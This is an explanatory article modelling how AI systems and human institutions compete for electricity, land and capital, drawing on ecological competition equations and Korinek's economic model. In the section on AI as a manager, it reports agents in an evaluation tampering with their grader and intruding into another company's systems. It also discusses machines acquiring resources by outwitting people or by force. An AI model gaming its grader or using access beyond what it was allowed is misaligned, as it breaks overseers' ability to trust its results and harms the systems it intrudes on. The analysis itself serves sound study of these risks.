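# Long-run competition between AI systems and human social institutions for resources

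## What competes, and for which resources

AI systems and human social institutions draw on some of the same limited resources. Data centres need electricity, land and capital, as do households, hospitals and factories. AI also takes up paid work that people would otherwise do, the attention of readers and officials, and the authority to make decisions, all of which are harder to measure. Economists, ecologists, evolutionary theorists and sociologists have built models of how this competition could develop over decades. Most of their methods are older than AI, and these researchers do not always agree on who the competitors are.

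### A shared grid in west London

In July 2022 the Greater London Authority, London's regional government, warned developers that the grid in three western boroughs was running out of capacity for new homes. The London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body, attributed the shortage largely to data centres in its *Call for Evidence* (2025). Their operators had come for the fibre-optic cables along the M4 motorway. In 2023 the 29 known data centres in the area accounted for 273 megawatts of west London's electricity demand, or 18%. Regulations required network companies to connect applicants in the order they applied, so large housing schemes late in the queue had to wait for the grid to be reinforced. Schemes of fewer than 25 homes could still go ahead.

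The GLA shortened the resulting delays to housing. Strauss (2024), in *West London electricity capacity constraints and energy planning*, reported that short-term fixes had unblocked 11,481 homes, nearly all of the delayed homes the GLA knew about. The figure had passed 12,000 by early 2025, according to the London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025). The long-term fix is an upgrade of the transmission network, which Strauss reported was scheduled for 2037.

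Companies, not AI systems, applied for the connections, and they competed with housing developers and the households that would have bought or rented from them. The data centres also served customers, some of whom presumably lived in the same boroughs. The London figures cover all data centres, whatever ran in them, so they overstate what AI alone took. The industry disputes that data centres caused the shortage. In 2022 one of its representatives blamed "under-investment by successive governments", which would mean that the data centres only exposed a failure of planning.

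Around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, the competition for electricity involves a supply contract rather than a queue, as in London. Liberty Utilities, which has about 49,000 customers there, buys some 75% of its power from a Nevada company, NV Energy. In March 2026, *Nevada utility to Lake Tahoe* (Carollo) reported that NV Energy would end the arrangement because of its "own resource needs"; one of its directors had said that data centres were driving requests to triple its peak capacity. Data centres are only part of the explanation, however. *Competitive bidding window for new Liberty energy supplier has closed* (Peterson, 2026) noted that the two companies had agreed in 2009 that the supply was temporary, and by December several suppliers had shown interest in taking over. Losing a competition for electricity usually leads to a delay or a higher bill, and rarely to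 a loss of power. Both utilities say that nobody around Lake Tahoe will lose service, but the mayor of South Lake Tahoe expects higher rates, as he told Laschinsky (2026) in *What's really going on with Tahoe's power situation?*

### Terms

An *institution* is a lasting human arrangement with its own rules and income, such as a household, firm, profession, court or state. A *resource* is anything limited that both AI systems and institutions need.

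A place in the queue for a grid connection can be a resource. Contracted offers for new connections to Britain's grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, mostly because of data centres. Ofgem, the energy regulator, suspects that many of these projects will never be built. People still make the rules for allocating places in the queue and can change them. In July 2026, Ofgem proposed a refundable fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for large data centres. Under that proposal, a 100-megawatt project would have to put down about £24 million to £71 million to hold its place.

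A *fixed factor* is an input to production that investment cannot multiply. Land is the usual example, and energy also counts, within limits. Economists argue over the label because it depends on the time frame. Investment can expand West London's grid over thirty years, but if the upgrade comes in 2037, the supply is fixed for a family that needs a home in 2027. Much of the disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic models is about which inputs their authors treat as fixed, and for how long.

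An *AI population* is all the running AI systems of a given kind. Its members are hard to count because a company can start or stop copies at will. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. The choice between counting these as 10,000 individuals or as one is arbitrary, so units of computing power are a safer measure of population size in a model. An *AI lineage* is a set of systems that inherit their weights (the numbers that training produces), their training recipe or their behaviour from a common source.

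### Tool, manager and owner

In west London, AI was at most a tool. AI is a tool when people or companies own the machines, choose the work and keep the proceeds. If those owners outbid a town for electricity, the town has lost to other people. Nearly all AI in 2026 is a tool in this sense, and Lo and Zhao observe that humans still have considerable influence over which systems run, attract funding and multiply.

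People can own a resource without controlling how it is used, though. AI acts as a manager when people keep the legal title to a resource but software decides how to use it. An opinion article in Scientific American, *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, imagines a company with a human owner in which machines handle operations and research. Parts of that arrangement exist in 2026, mostly for bounded tasks and within budgets that people set. The value of the owner's title then depends on whether the owner can understand the software's decisions and reverse them. Lo and Zhao cite a case in which human ownership of computing power did not determine what AI agents used it for. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the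 production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An AI system would be an owner, in law or in fact, if it kept resources for itself, earned from them, and spent the earnings on keeping itself running or making more copies of itself. As of 2026, no AI system does this on a scale that economists could measure. The Hugging Face intrusion was unauthorised use of another company's machines, which is much less than holding them.

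As long as AI is a tool, a government that dislikes the outcome of this competition can tax the AI's owners or spread ownership more widely. Neither measure would apply to resources that no person controls.

An AI lineage can expand and displace something else without owning anything. Wheat, for example, covers many fields because people plant it. Lo and Zhao similarly argue that AI lineages spread through deployment, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention, all without needing an intention to reproduce. Evolutionary models can therefore apply to AI that is still entirely a tool.

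### How two populations can affect each other

Ecologists classify the relation between two populations by how each affects the other's growth. The same scheme works for an institution and a population of AI systems.

| Relation | Effect on the institution | Effect on the AI population | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Negative | Negative | A housing scheme and a data centre on a full grid |
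| Mutualism | Positive | Positive | A firm that earns more with AI and buys more computing power |
| Exploitation | Negative for one side | Positive for the other | AI services that grow while their side effects impoverish a town |
| Indifference | None | None | Machines and people that use different resources in different places |

The same pair can have several of these relations at once, and their combined effect is what matters. If AI software saves a hospital £300,000 a year after fees, while demand from data centres adds £100,000 to its annual electricity bill, the hospital is £200,000 better off and the software company has a customer, so the relation is mutualism. If demand then grows until the extra cost of electricity is £400,000, the hospital loses £100,000 a year, although the software works as well as before. The hospital keeps paying for the software, even though the growth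 of such services is harming it, because cancelling would lose the savings and barely change the price of electricity.

A relation can also change because one side comes to need the other less. In their review of biological research on mutualism, Lo and Zhao note that partners may lose the incentive to cooperate as their dependence changes. AI systems depend on people to build chips, run power stations, repair machines and pay for the output. Each time machines learn to perform one of these services, there is one less reason for the AI population's growth to track human welfare.

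Change need not harm people. The Scientific American article notes that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, because new ways of living did not abolish the old ones. It describes a hopeful possibility that machines might one day mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us. This is not absurd, since machines do not need oxygen or food. But they do need electricity, and west London's data centres were built near existing cables, where people also lived.

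### From Butler to the present models

The English writer Samuel Butler obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. On 13 June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. In it, he described machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Butler expected machines to become the superior race, and people to become to them what horses and dogs are to us.

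Butler did not think servitude to machines would be unpleasant. He argued that people generally treat their livestock well because they depend on it, and that machines would depend on people to bring forth their young, feed them, mend them and turn their dead into new machines. This dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought possible, "inasmuch as man's interest lies in that direction". The resource machines were already taking, he wrote, was the working lives of the growing number of people who tended them. He ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

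It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant any of this. The argument from kindness has an obvious flaw, since farmers depend on sheep and also eat them. Butler answered only that machines could not eat us. In another essay, *Lucubratio Ebria*, he took a friendlier view, in which people and machines evolve together and human abilities grow. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) surveys such ideas since Butler's day and includes both cooperative and fearful versions.

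Butler's condition became a technical question in the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann sketched a machine that could copy itself. It would carry a description of itself and use construction arms to assemble a duplicate from the spare parts around it. The sketch was enough to show that machines could, in principle, reproduce without human help.

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected a new class of organisms to appear within fifty to a hundred years, first designed by humans but able to reproduce and evolve into something else. They argued that this evolution would be extremely fast because the organisms would have at least partial conscious control over their own reproduction. An improvement acquired in one generation could pass directly to the next, whereas biological evolution depends on favorable chance mutations. They thought the outcome could be a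 disaster or a thing of beauty and urged people to start shaping it at once.

Farmer and Belin's best example at the time, the computer virus, was modest. In the report version of their essay (1990), they checked viruses against a list of properties of living things and found that viruses had most of them but still evolved mainly through human programmers. They also described VENUS, a simulation in which small programs competed inside a computer's memory. Each memory location received resources at a steady rate, like sunshine, and a program could run only where there were enough of them. When resources were plentiful, simple self-copying programs emerged from partly random starting points. VENUS is evidence that competition for a resource can arise among programs, but it didn't test how they would fare against people, because the programs were sealed off from the rest of the computer.

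Models from the last decade include people again. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which humans and machines bid for scarce inputs that both need. Lo and Zhao have turned Butler's argument from dependence into an evolutionary model and found that it holds only under certain conditions. Others have studied competition among AI developers and the gradual loss of human influence as societies come to rely on AI.

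### What counts as winning

Ecologists measure competitive success by numbers, so a population wins if it persists or grows. By this measure Butler's livestock did very well out of domestication, because there are a great many cattle. Economists measure income, or what income buys. Sociologists who study organisations measure survival, meaning how many organisations of a given type, such as newspapers, banks or law firms, open, close and last. Survival and income can give different results. A newspaper can fail while every one of its journalists finds a better-paid job, and a bank can survive after dismissing most of its staff.

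Whether households' income or their share of total income matters more depends on what they want to buy. Suppose households receive 60 units of an economy that produces 100, and later receive 100 units of an economy that produces 1,000. Their income has risen by two thirds, while their share has fallen from 60% to 10%. The higher income lets them buy more of the goods that factories can produce in larger quantities, but their share matters more for a resource in fixed supply, such as land, because the holders of the other 900 units can bid for the same plots.

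The Scientific American article describes a thought experiment in which the measures give conflicting results. Two future states run on AI, and their citizens no longer contribute much to the economy. One tries to meet its people's every wish, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second grows more powerful, may take over the first, and may eventually dispense with its own inhabitants. A sociologist counting organisations would record a state that survived and expanded. An economist would see its people's income fall behind long before an ecologist saw their numbers drop.

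## Ecological models of populations that share a resource

Ecologists use a standard pair of equations, the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, to model two populations that draw on the same limited supply. Vito Volterra published a version in 1926, and Alfred Lotka analysed it further in 1932. The equations assume that a population grows faster the more of it there is, and that something eventually stops its growth. This is also roughly true of a chain of clinics or a fleet of AI agents, so the equations can also describe populations that aren't alive.

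### From one population to two

A population with unlimited resources grows in proportion to its own size. If N is its size and r is the growth rate per member, it adds rN members per unit of time. In a limited environment, growth slows as space and food run out. The *carrying capacity*, K, is the largest population that the environment can sustain when no competitor is present. The share of room still free is (K − N)/K, and the logistic equation multiplies the potential growth by this share:

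dN/dt = rN × (K − N)/K

Here dN/dt is the change in the population per unit of time. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause (1934) fitted the equation to *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal, grown in half a cubic centimetre of liquid. He started with five animals and estimated K at 375 and r at 2.3 per day. The population was growing at almost 95% of its potential rate after one day, when there were about 20 animals, and at less than 2% of it after four days, when there were 369.

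A competitor also takes up room, but its members may need more or less of it. Gause therefore counted in "places". The *competition coefficient* α is the number of places for population 1 that one member of population 2 occupies, and β is the number of places for population 2 that one member of population 1 occupies. A coefficient is zero if the two populations use different things, close to 1 if they use the same things in the same amounts, and above 1 if the rival is wasteful. The logistic equation then becomes a pair:

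dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁)/K₂

### Four outcomes and a worked example

Let population 1 be activity that people run and population 2 be activity that AI systems run, each measured in its own units. Which of them lasts depends on whether a small remnant of one could grow while the other is at its carrying capacity. A remnant of human activity can grow if K₁ > αK₂, and a remnant of AI activity can grow if K₂ > βK₁.

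| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| K₁ > αK₂ and K₂ < βK₁ | Human activity persists and AI activity disappears |
| K₁ < αK₂ and K₂ > βK₁ | AI activity persists and human activity disappears |
| K₁ > αK₂ and K₂ > βK₁ | Both persist |
| K₁ < αK₂ and K₂ < βK₁ | Either can exclude the other, depending on the starting point |

According to lecture notes from West Virginia University, growth rates and starting numbers affect the outcome of competition only when neither population can grow while it is rare and the other is abundant.

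Suppose that human activity has a carrying capacity of 100 units and AI activity has a carrying capacity of 150. Each unit of AI activity uses as much human capacity as 0.8 units of human activity (α = 0.8), and each unit of human activity uses as much AI capacity as 0.5 units of AI activity (β = 0.5). When AI activity is at capacity, it uses the equivalent of 0.8 × 150 = 120 units of human capacity, which exceeds the 100 available, so a small amount of human activity cannot grow. When human activity is at capacity, it uses only 0.5 × 100 = 50 of the 150 units of AI capacity, so a small amount of AI activity can grow. With these values, AI activity eventually displaces human activity entirely.

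For two populations to coexist, each must be able to increase from low numbers when the other is at its own equilibrium. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* gives this condition and warns that many textbooks state it wrongly. In this example, the human side does not meet the condition, even though both coefficients are below 1, because AI's capacity is so much larger.

Now let both coefficients be 0.5. AI at capacity occupies 75 human places, which leaves 25 free, so both sides persist. The course notes *LV Competition Model with Solutions* give the sizes at which they settle:

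N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂)/(1 − αβ) and N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁)/(1 − αβ)

The human side settles at 25/0.75, or about 33, and the AI side at 100/0.75, or about 133. Coexistence in this sense can still be a large loss for humans, because human activity is a third of what it would be without AI.

If AI's capacity then rises, each 10-unit increase reduces the human side by about 6.7 units. When AI's capacity reaches 200, it occupies all 100 human places and the human side falls to zero. The overlap between them stays the same throughout, because each unit of AI takes up as much human room as before.

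These results can take a long time to appear in the model. With α at 0.8 and AI's capacity at 150, human activity that has already become small changes at a rate of r₁ × (1 − 1.2), or −0.2r₁. If human activity can expand by at most 5% a year under ideal conditions, it shrinks by 1% a year and takes about 70 years to halve. A statistician with only a few years of data could easily miss such a decline.

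### What Gause found in his test tubes

Gause put *Paramecium caudatum* in the same tubes as a smaller relative, *Paramecium aurelia*, and gave them a fixed ration of bacteria every day. He measured the total volume of each species because they differ in size. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* reached a volume of 105 and *P. caudatum* 64. Gause inferred that a unit volume of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit volume of *P. aurelia*, and used that ratio and its inverse, 0.61, as the competition coefficients.

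By the fifth day, the mixed tubes contained about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they needed as much food as 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly what the ration could support. Until then, both species had been growing on unused food. Afterwards, one could grow only at the other's expense, and *P. caudatum* declined until it died out. Doubling the food roughly doubled both species' carrying capacities, but *P. aurelia* still displaced *P. caudatum*.

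Gause's coefficients alone do not explain this result. Because 1.64 × 64 is 105, they predict an exact tie, in which any mixture of the two species could last. His daily sampling broke the tie. Each day he removed a tenth of each tube to count the animals and then destroyed the sample, and *P. aurelia* grew back faster, at 1.12 per day against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*. At those rates, *P. aurelia* can replace the daily loss when about 9% of places are free, while *P. caudatum* needs about 13%. *P. aurelia* therefore kept the tubes too full for *P. caudatum* to replace its losses.

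Growth rates can affect the outcome of competition when something keeps removing members of both populations. In an economy, bankruptcies, retirements and expiring leases do this. If AI firms can fill a vacancy in weeks and a public body needs two years, each round of turnover may favour AI even if the two are otherwise evenly matched.

Gause's competition coefficients also changed with the conditions. In one oatmeal broth, a single *Stylonychia*, another microscopic animal, took the place of 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a denser broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly affected *Stylonychia*, but *Stylonychia* barely affected it. Even in the carefully controlled tubes, *P. caudatum* at first grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because the smaller species brought the bacteria closer to an ideal density. This benefit vanished as food ran short. A relationship that helps both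 sides when resources are plentiful is therefore a poor guide to what happens when they are scarce. Gause cautioned in his preface that competition often did not follow the simple theory.

### Tilman's rule

The Lotka-Volterra coefficients measure how much two populations hinder each other but leave out what they consume. The ecologist David Tilman added the resource to the model. Each population has a resource level, written R*, at which its growth balances its losses. If several populations depend on one resource, the one with the lowest R* displaces the others.

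Suppose one population breaks even when 5 units of a nutrient are left in the water, and another breaks even when 3 are left. Both grow while there are more than 5. The population that can live on 3 keeps growing after the other has stopped, and draws the nutrient down until its rival starves. This can happen even if the surviving population starts out smaller and grows more slowly when the nutrient is plentiful. The 9% and 13% of free places in Gause's tubes are break-even levels of the same kind.

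Tilman describes his 1976 and 1977 tests as the first experiments to show that theory could predict the outcome of competition between species. Ryabov and Blasius (2011) also regard the rule as experimentally confirmed, but cite a dissenting paper. For AI systems and institutions, the rule shifts the focus from which uses the most electricity or capital to which can keep going when little is left.

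*Competitive exclusion* is the result that two populations cannot both persist in a constant environment if the same single resource limits both. LibreTexts' *Single-resource phase space* explains it with a graph. Each population has a line marking the combinations of the two population sizes at which it stops growing. With only one resource, the lines are parallel and never cross, so the two populations cannot both hold steady. Parallel lines correspond to αβ = 1 in the Lotka-Volterra equations. In the worked example αβ is 0.4 or 0.25, so the human and AI sides must depend partly on different things.

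### Why exclusion often fails

Eating different food can be enough to keep one species from excluding another. In Gause's tubes, *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia* but survived with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure, explains that yeast was the main food of *P. bursaria*, whereas the other two species relied mostly on bacteria floating in the liquid. Ecologists call a species' way of living, including what it eats, its niche.

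Separate niches are harder to find in open water. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how so many species of plankton could live together in a simple habitat with only a few limiting resources, a question that became known as the paradox of the plankton. One of his answers was that the seasons change before any one species can eliminate the others.

In the worked example, this could happen if both coefficients stay at 0.5 and AI's capacity switches between 150 and 230 every ten years, perhaps because investment booms and then collapses. If AI activity quickly follows its capacity, a small human remnant grows at 0.25r₁ when that capacity is 150 and shrinks at 0.15r₁ when it is 230. The remnant grows on average, although a permanent capacity of 230 would have excluded it.

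Later ecologists found many other ways for competitors to coexist. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) mentions models that include spatial differences, time delays or seasons. Predators that compete for the same prey can also coexist by rising and falling in lasting cycles, and *Global Continuation of Stable Periodic Orbits in Systems of Competing Predators* (2025) sets out methods to prove this kind of coexistence. Tilman showed that, in theory, any number of species can coexist if the relative supply of two or more resources varies from place to place. West London had plentiful fibre-optic cable but little spare grid capacity, and a region with little cable but plenty of spare grid capacity would suit different users.

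The ecologist Peter Chesson organised these explanations by separating niche differences from fitness differences. Two populations have different niches when they use different resources, or the same ones at different times. These differences give whichever population becomes rare a chance to recover. A fitness difference is one population's overall advantage, which tends to drive the other out. Both populations persist only if their niches differ enough to offset the fitness difference.

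In the Lotka-Volterra equations, niche overlap is √(αβ) and AI's fitness advantage is (K₂/K₁) × √(α/β). When AI is the fitter side, AI and human institutions both persist as long as this advantage is less than 1/√(αβ).

| α | β | AI capacity | Overlap | Largest advantage that allows coexistence | AI's advantage | Human activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 1.90 | Excluded |
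| 0.5 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | Settles at 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Falls to zero |

A profession may keep all of its special skills and customers and still disappear because its AI rival's capacity has grown. The more specialised the profession is, the larger the capacity advantage it can withstand. But if the two overlap at all in the resources they use, a large enough AI capacity will always exclude the profession.

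### When each population helps the other

In mutualism, the competition terms change from minus to plus, because each population gives the other more room:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ + aN₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ + bN₁)/K₂

The coefficients a and b now measure how much each side helps the other. With capacities of 100 and 150 and both coefficients at 0.2, human activity settles at about 135 and AI activity at about 177, both higher than they would be alone. If the product of a and b reaches 1, both grow without limit because each side's growth increases the other's. VBD Hub's *Competitive dynamics* notes that realistic models therefore include some form of saturation, so that the help levels off.

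AI can help people while taking up their resources. Suppose that AI's capacity is 200 and that each unit takes up half a human place but provides services worth 0.2 of one. The net coefficient is 0.3, and with β at 0.5 the human side settles at 47 instead of falling to zero. But if the services can never add more than 20 places in total, the human side settles at only 27, and it disappears once AI's capacity reaches 240. In this case the services only delay exclusion, because AI's demand for resources keeps growing after their benefit levels off.

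Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, sets out a larger model of mutualism between people and AI. In it, people supply AI systems with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI systems supply prediction, coordination and physical help. The model follows each party's resources, trust and social legitimacy, as well as the development of each AI system. If x stands for all these variables, the equation is:

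dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here b is outside support, the matrix A represents the balance between mutual benefits and restraining forces such as governance, and the last term prevents runaway growth. Chakraborty proves that if the restraining forces are strong enough relative to the benefits, there is exactly one equilibrium, and society reaches it from any starting point. This condition corresponds to keeping ab below 1 in the simpler equations.

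The proof depends on the strong assumption that society always moves in whatever direction most quickly raises a score for coexistence. The score combines safety, usefulness, reversibility and AI development, and subtracts conflict. Companies and governments pursue other goals, so the proof does not show that a real society would settle in this way.

Chakraborty also simulated a smaller version with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict.

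| Measure | Moderate governance | No governance | Excessive governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence index | 0.991 | 0.320 | 0.352 |
| AI domination index | 0.000 | 0.452 | 0.000 |
| Conflict | 0.060 | 0.374 | 0.207 |
| Recovery time after a shock | 23.2 | 41.4 | 67.8 |

One requirement for a high coexistence score is high AI development, so a society that deliberately kept AI weak would score poorly even if its people were content. The low score under excessive governance therefore does not necessarily mean that people fared badly.

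In another test, Chakraborty varied the starting levels of AI development and governance over a grid of 1,225 combinations. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gained much. The initial level of AI development affected the outcome most. This dependence on starting levels resembles the Lotka-Volterra case in which a large enough head start decides the winner. It also means that the simulated society does not meet the condition in the proof, under which every starting point would lead to the same outcome.

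The percentages are shares of a grid, not probabilities. Chakraborty did not estimate the parameters from data and describes the simulations as tests of whether the model behaves as the theory predicts. Within this model, raising the benefit AI gets from the relation helped coexistence up to a point and then led to domination.

### Contests over a single prize

Some resources, such as a building site, a licence or a grid connection, go to one party or the other. The war of attrition models a contest for such a resource. Both sides bear losses for as long as they compete, and the one that holds out longer gets the resource.

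Suppose two sides dispute a site worth £10 million, and each month of dispute costs each side £1 million. If everyone held out for exactly five months, someone who held out a day longer would win every time. A behaviour is *evolutionarily stable* if no small group of variants can take over by multiplying faster, so holding out for a fixed period is never stable. The stable behaviour is to be willing to hold out for a random time that averages ten months (£10 million divided by £1 million a month). The dispute ends when the first side gives up, which takes five months on average. On average, then, each side spends £5 million for an even chance of winning £10 million, and together they spend as much as the site is worth. Tossing a coin on the first day would have left each side £5 million better off on average.

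Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, apply the model to people and AI. They suggest that competition for resources may lead to conventions for sharing and to unequal equilibria, in which the two sides behave differently. If one side can clearly wait longer, the other may do best to give up at once. AI may not be the patient side. Software costs little to keep waiting, but a company with a warehouse full of idle chips may lose far more each month than a developer with an empty field.

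West London's first-come, first-served rule for grid connections was a convention of this kind, since it settled without a costly dispute who would give way. It also made waiting cheap, which encourages speculative applications. For a company whose capital costs 8% a year, Ofgem's proposed deposit would add about £1.9 million to £5.7 million to the annual cost of keeping a 100-megawatt project in the queue. This might drive out projects that nobody seriously intends to build, but the companies with the most capital could still wait longest.

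### How far the analogy holds

In *Civil Wars*, Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020) derive the equations from economics rather than biology, using two computer companies that reinvest part of their profits in a market of limited size. They then let one company attack the other with a computer virus, at a cost to itself. The attacker cannot win from some starting positions, whatever strategy it chooses. Sociologists have used related equations to model organisations, whose rates of opening and closing depend on how many already exist.

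AI fits this account less well than an ordinary company does. A *Paramecium* population grows from the cells already in the tube, but investors can pay for a hundred thousand new chips before the previous ones have earned anything, or stop paying overnight. The number of AI systems depends on what investors expect, so the smooth growth curves don't predict it reliably. Tilman's comparison of break-even points is more robust because most investors eventually want a return, though anyone with outside support can operate below break-even.

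Human institutions can have outside support too. In the earlier case where AI excludes the human side, with α at 0.8, AI's capacity at 150 and a maximum human growth rate of 5% a year, a steady transfer of about 0.32 units a year would hold human activity at 20 indefinitely. Taxes already support schools and courts in this way, so they do not have to win customers to survive. Exclusion can therefore be prevented if someone is willing and able to pay for the transfer.

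AI's capacity also changes with better chips, cheaper power and new abilities, whereas an experimenter sets the amount of food in a test tube. If AI's capacity grew by 10% a year, it would rise from 150 to 200 in about three years, but the resulting decline in human activity would take decades. An institution could therefore lose its long-term position well before the loss was visible in its budget.

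A larger supply for everyone would not change which side wins. Doubling both capacities leaves every condition in the table of outcomes unchanged, just as doubling the food did not save *P. caudatum*. If the two sides can coexist, both end up twice as large, so new power stations would help people in absolute terms. But they would rescue an institution facing exclusion only if they raised its capacity faster than AI's or reduced the overlap.

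People can also use laws to reduce the overlap in resource use. If a government reserved enough electricity and land for 40 units of human activity, competition from AI could not push human activity below 40, however large AI's capacity became. The protection would last only as long as the government could enforce it.

The equations overstate how well institutions can recover, because they allow a population to shrink to a thousandth of its size and then grow back when conditions improve. A hospital that has lost most of its surgeons may have to close, and reopening it would mean training new ones. The argument for survival in a changing environment is therefore weaker for institutions than for plankton, since a single bad decade can end an institution.

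The equations also treat all AI systems as identical, which leaves out selection among them. They include the amount of activity but not who owns it. If human activity falls to zero and AI activity rises to 200 units, people might own all 200 units and live on the proceeds, or own none.

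## How machines could outbid people for land and energy

The ecological equations take carrying capacities and competition coefficients as given. Anton Korinek's economic model derives them from what people and machines produce, what they need to sustain themselves, and who owns the land. In his model, a machine can compete with people or benefit them, depending on how much it produces.

### People and machines on the same terms

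Economists usually treat people as agents who consume, work and have preferences, and machines as objects that people buy and use until they wear out. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treated both as entities that absorb spending, supply work and multiply if they absorb enough. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he explained in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same."

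The model doesn't require machines to be conscious or to want anything. Each population changes according to a growth function:

L′ = G(x) × L

Here L is the size of the population, L′ is its size in the next period, and x is spending per member. *Subsistence income*, s, is the spending per member at which G equals 1, so the population stays the same size. It covers food, housing and the cost of raising children for people, and electricity, repairs and replacements for machines.

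Both populations also need a fixed factor, T, such as land or energy. In Korinek's simplest example, total output is:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

The subscripts h and m stand for humans and machines, A is the productivity of each, and α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the fixed factor. The plus sign means machines can do any work that people do. Each additional unit of labour raises output by less than the one before, because there is less land per unit.

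### How many people and machines the land can support

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) used the term *absorption frontier* for all the combinations of human and machine population sizes that an economy can sustain. Suppose there are 100 plots of land and landowners receive 30% of output. Each person does one unit of work and needs one unit of output a year. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce 100 units a year. Of these, 70 go to wages and 30 to rent, so the average person receives 0.7 units from work and 0.3 from land.

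If we now add a machine that needs one unit of upkeep a year, as a person does, but does 1.2 times as much work, output rises by 0.84 units (1.2 × 0.7), which is 0.16 less than the machine needs. That shortfall has to come out of what people consume. Losing one person frees one unit of consumption but also removes 0.7 units of production, a net saving of only 0.3 units, so the number of people falls by about 0.53 (0.16 ÷ 0.3) for each machine.

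If the machine instead does twice as much work as a person, it adds 1.4 units and still needs one. The surplus of 0.4 can support another 1.33 people. In Korinek's notation, machines start to enlarge the human population when (1−α)A_m/s_m exceeds A_h/s_h, which here means a machine must do at least 1.43 times as much work as a person for the same upkeep. A machine that is only slightly better than a person still reduces the number of people the economy can support.

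This benefit runs out as machines multiply, because each new one adds less than the last. The human population is largest when one more machine would produce just enough to cover its own upkeep. Whether the economy stops adding machines at that point depends on who owns the land. The table continues the example with machines that do twice as much work as a person.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Wage for one person's work |
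|---|---|---|---|
| People (no machines exist) | 100 | 0 | 0.70 |
| People own all of it | 132 | 88 | 0.50 |
| People and machines own half each | 92 | 277 | 0.40 |
| Machines own all of it | 0 | 504 | 0.35 |

When people own all the land, machines receive only their upkeep, and people receive their own wages and all the rent. Korinek says this could mean either that people own the machines as well or that the machines "are emancipated but broke". The wage then covers only half of what a person needs to live, but the human population is still larger than it was without machines because rent covers the other half. When machines own half the land, total output is 3.7 times what it was without machines, but the human population is smaller. People would have to own about 56% of the land to keep their population at its original size.

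The example assumes, as Malthus did, that people have more children until their income falls to subsistence. Families in rich countries do not behave this way, so for them the second row would mean higher incomes rather than more people.

### How machines could come to own land

Korinek considers legal and illegal ways machines could acquire resources. Within a market economy, they could start with some property or accumulate it by being more productive or more patient than people. Outside the market, they could outwit people or use force. His example is the computer virus, which takes computing power without paying for it.

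AI systems could acquire land from people through fair sales if they are more patient than the sellers. Suppose a plot brings in 1.5 units of rent a year. A person who discounts the future at 5% a year values it at 30 units, while an AI system that discounts at 2% values it at 75. A sale at 50 leaves both better off by their own standards, but the seller's grandchildren will not inherit the land. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) expected people to be tempted by such offers, so Korinek's policy options include property rights that people cannot sell to machines.

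The last row of the table shows an economy without people. Its 504 machines produce 504 units and spend all of them on electricity, repairs and replacements, so they are one another's customers. A common objection is that such an economy would have no customers, which Korinek calls a fallacy. It would need machines that can mine, build chips and run power stations without human help, which machines in 2026 cannot do.

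The nearest precedent is the replacement of horses by tractors. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, notes that horses and people lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms. Horses owned no land, so they had no rental income to live on when their work lost its value. People still own land, but some own far more than others.

### Ten times the labour on the same land

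Even if people own everything, a large supply of machine labour can make many of them poorer. In an example with the same 100 plots, machines increase total labour tenfold. Output equals (total labour)^0.7 × (land)^0.3, and a unit of machine labour counts the same as a unit of human labour.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total labour | 100 | 1,000 |
| Output | 100 | 501 |
| Wage per unit of labour | 0.70 | 0.35 |
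| Rent per plot | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Plots that one wage can rent | 2.33 | 0.23 |

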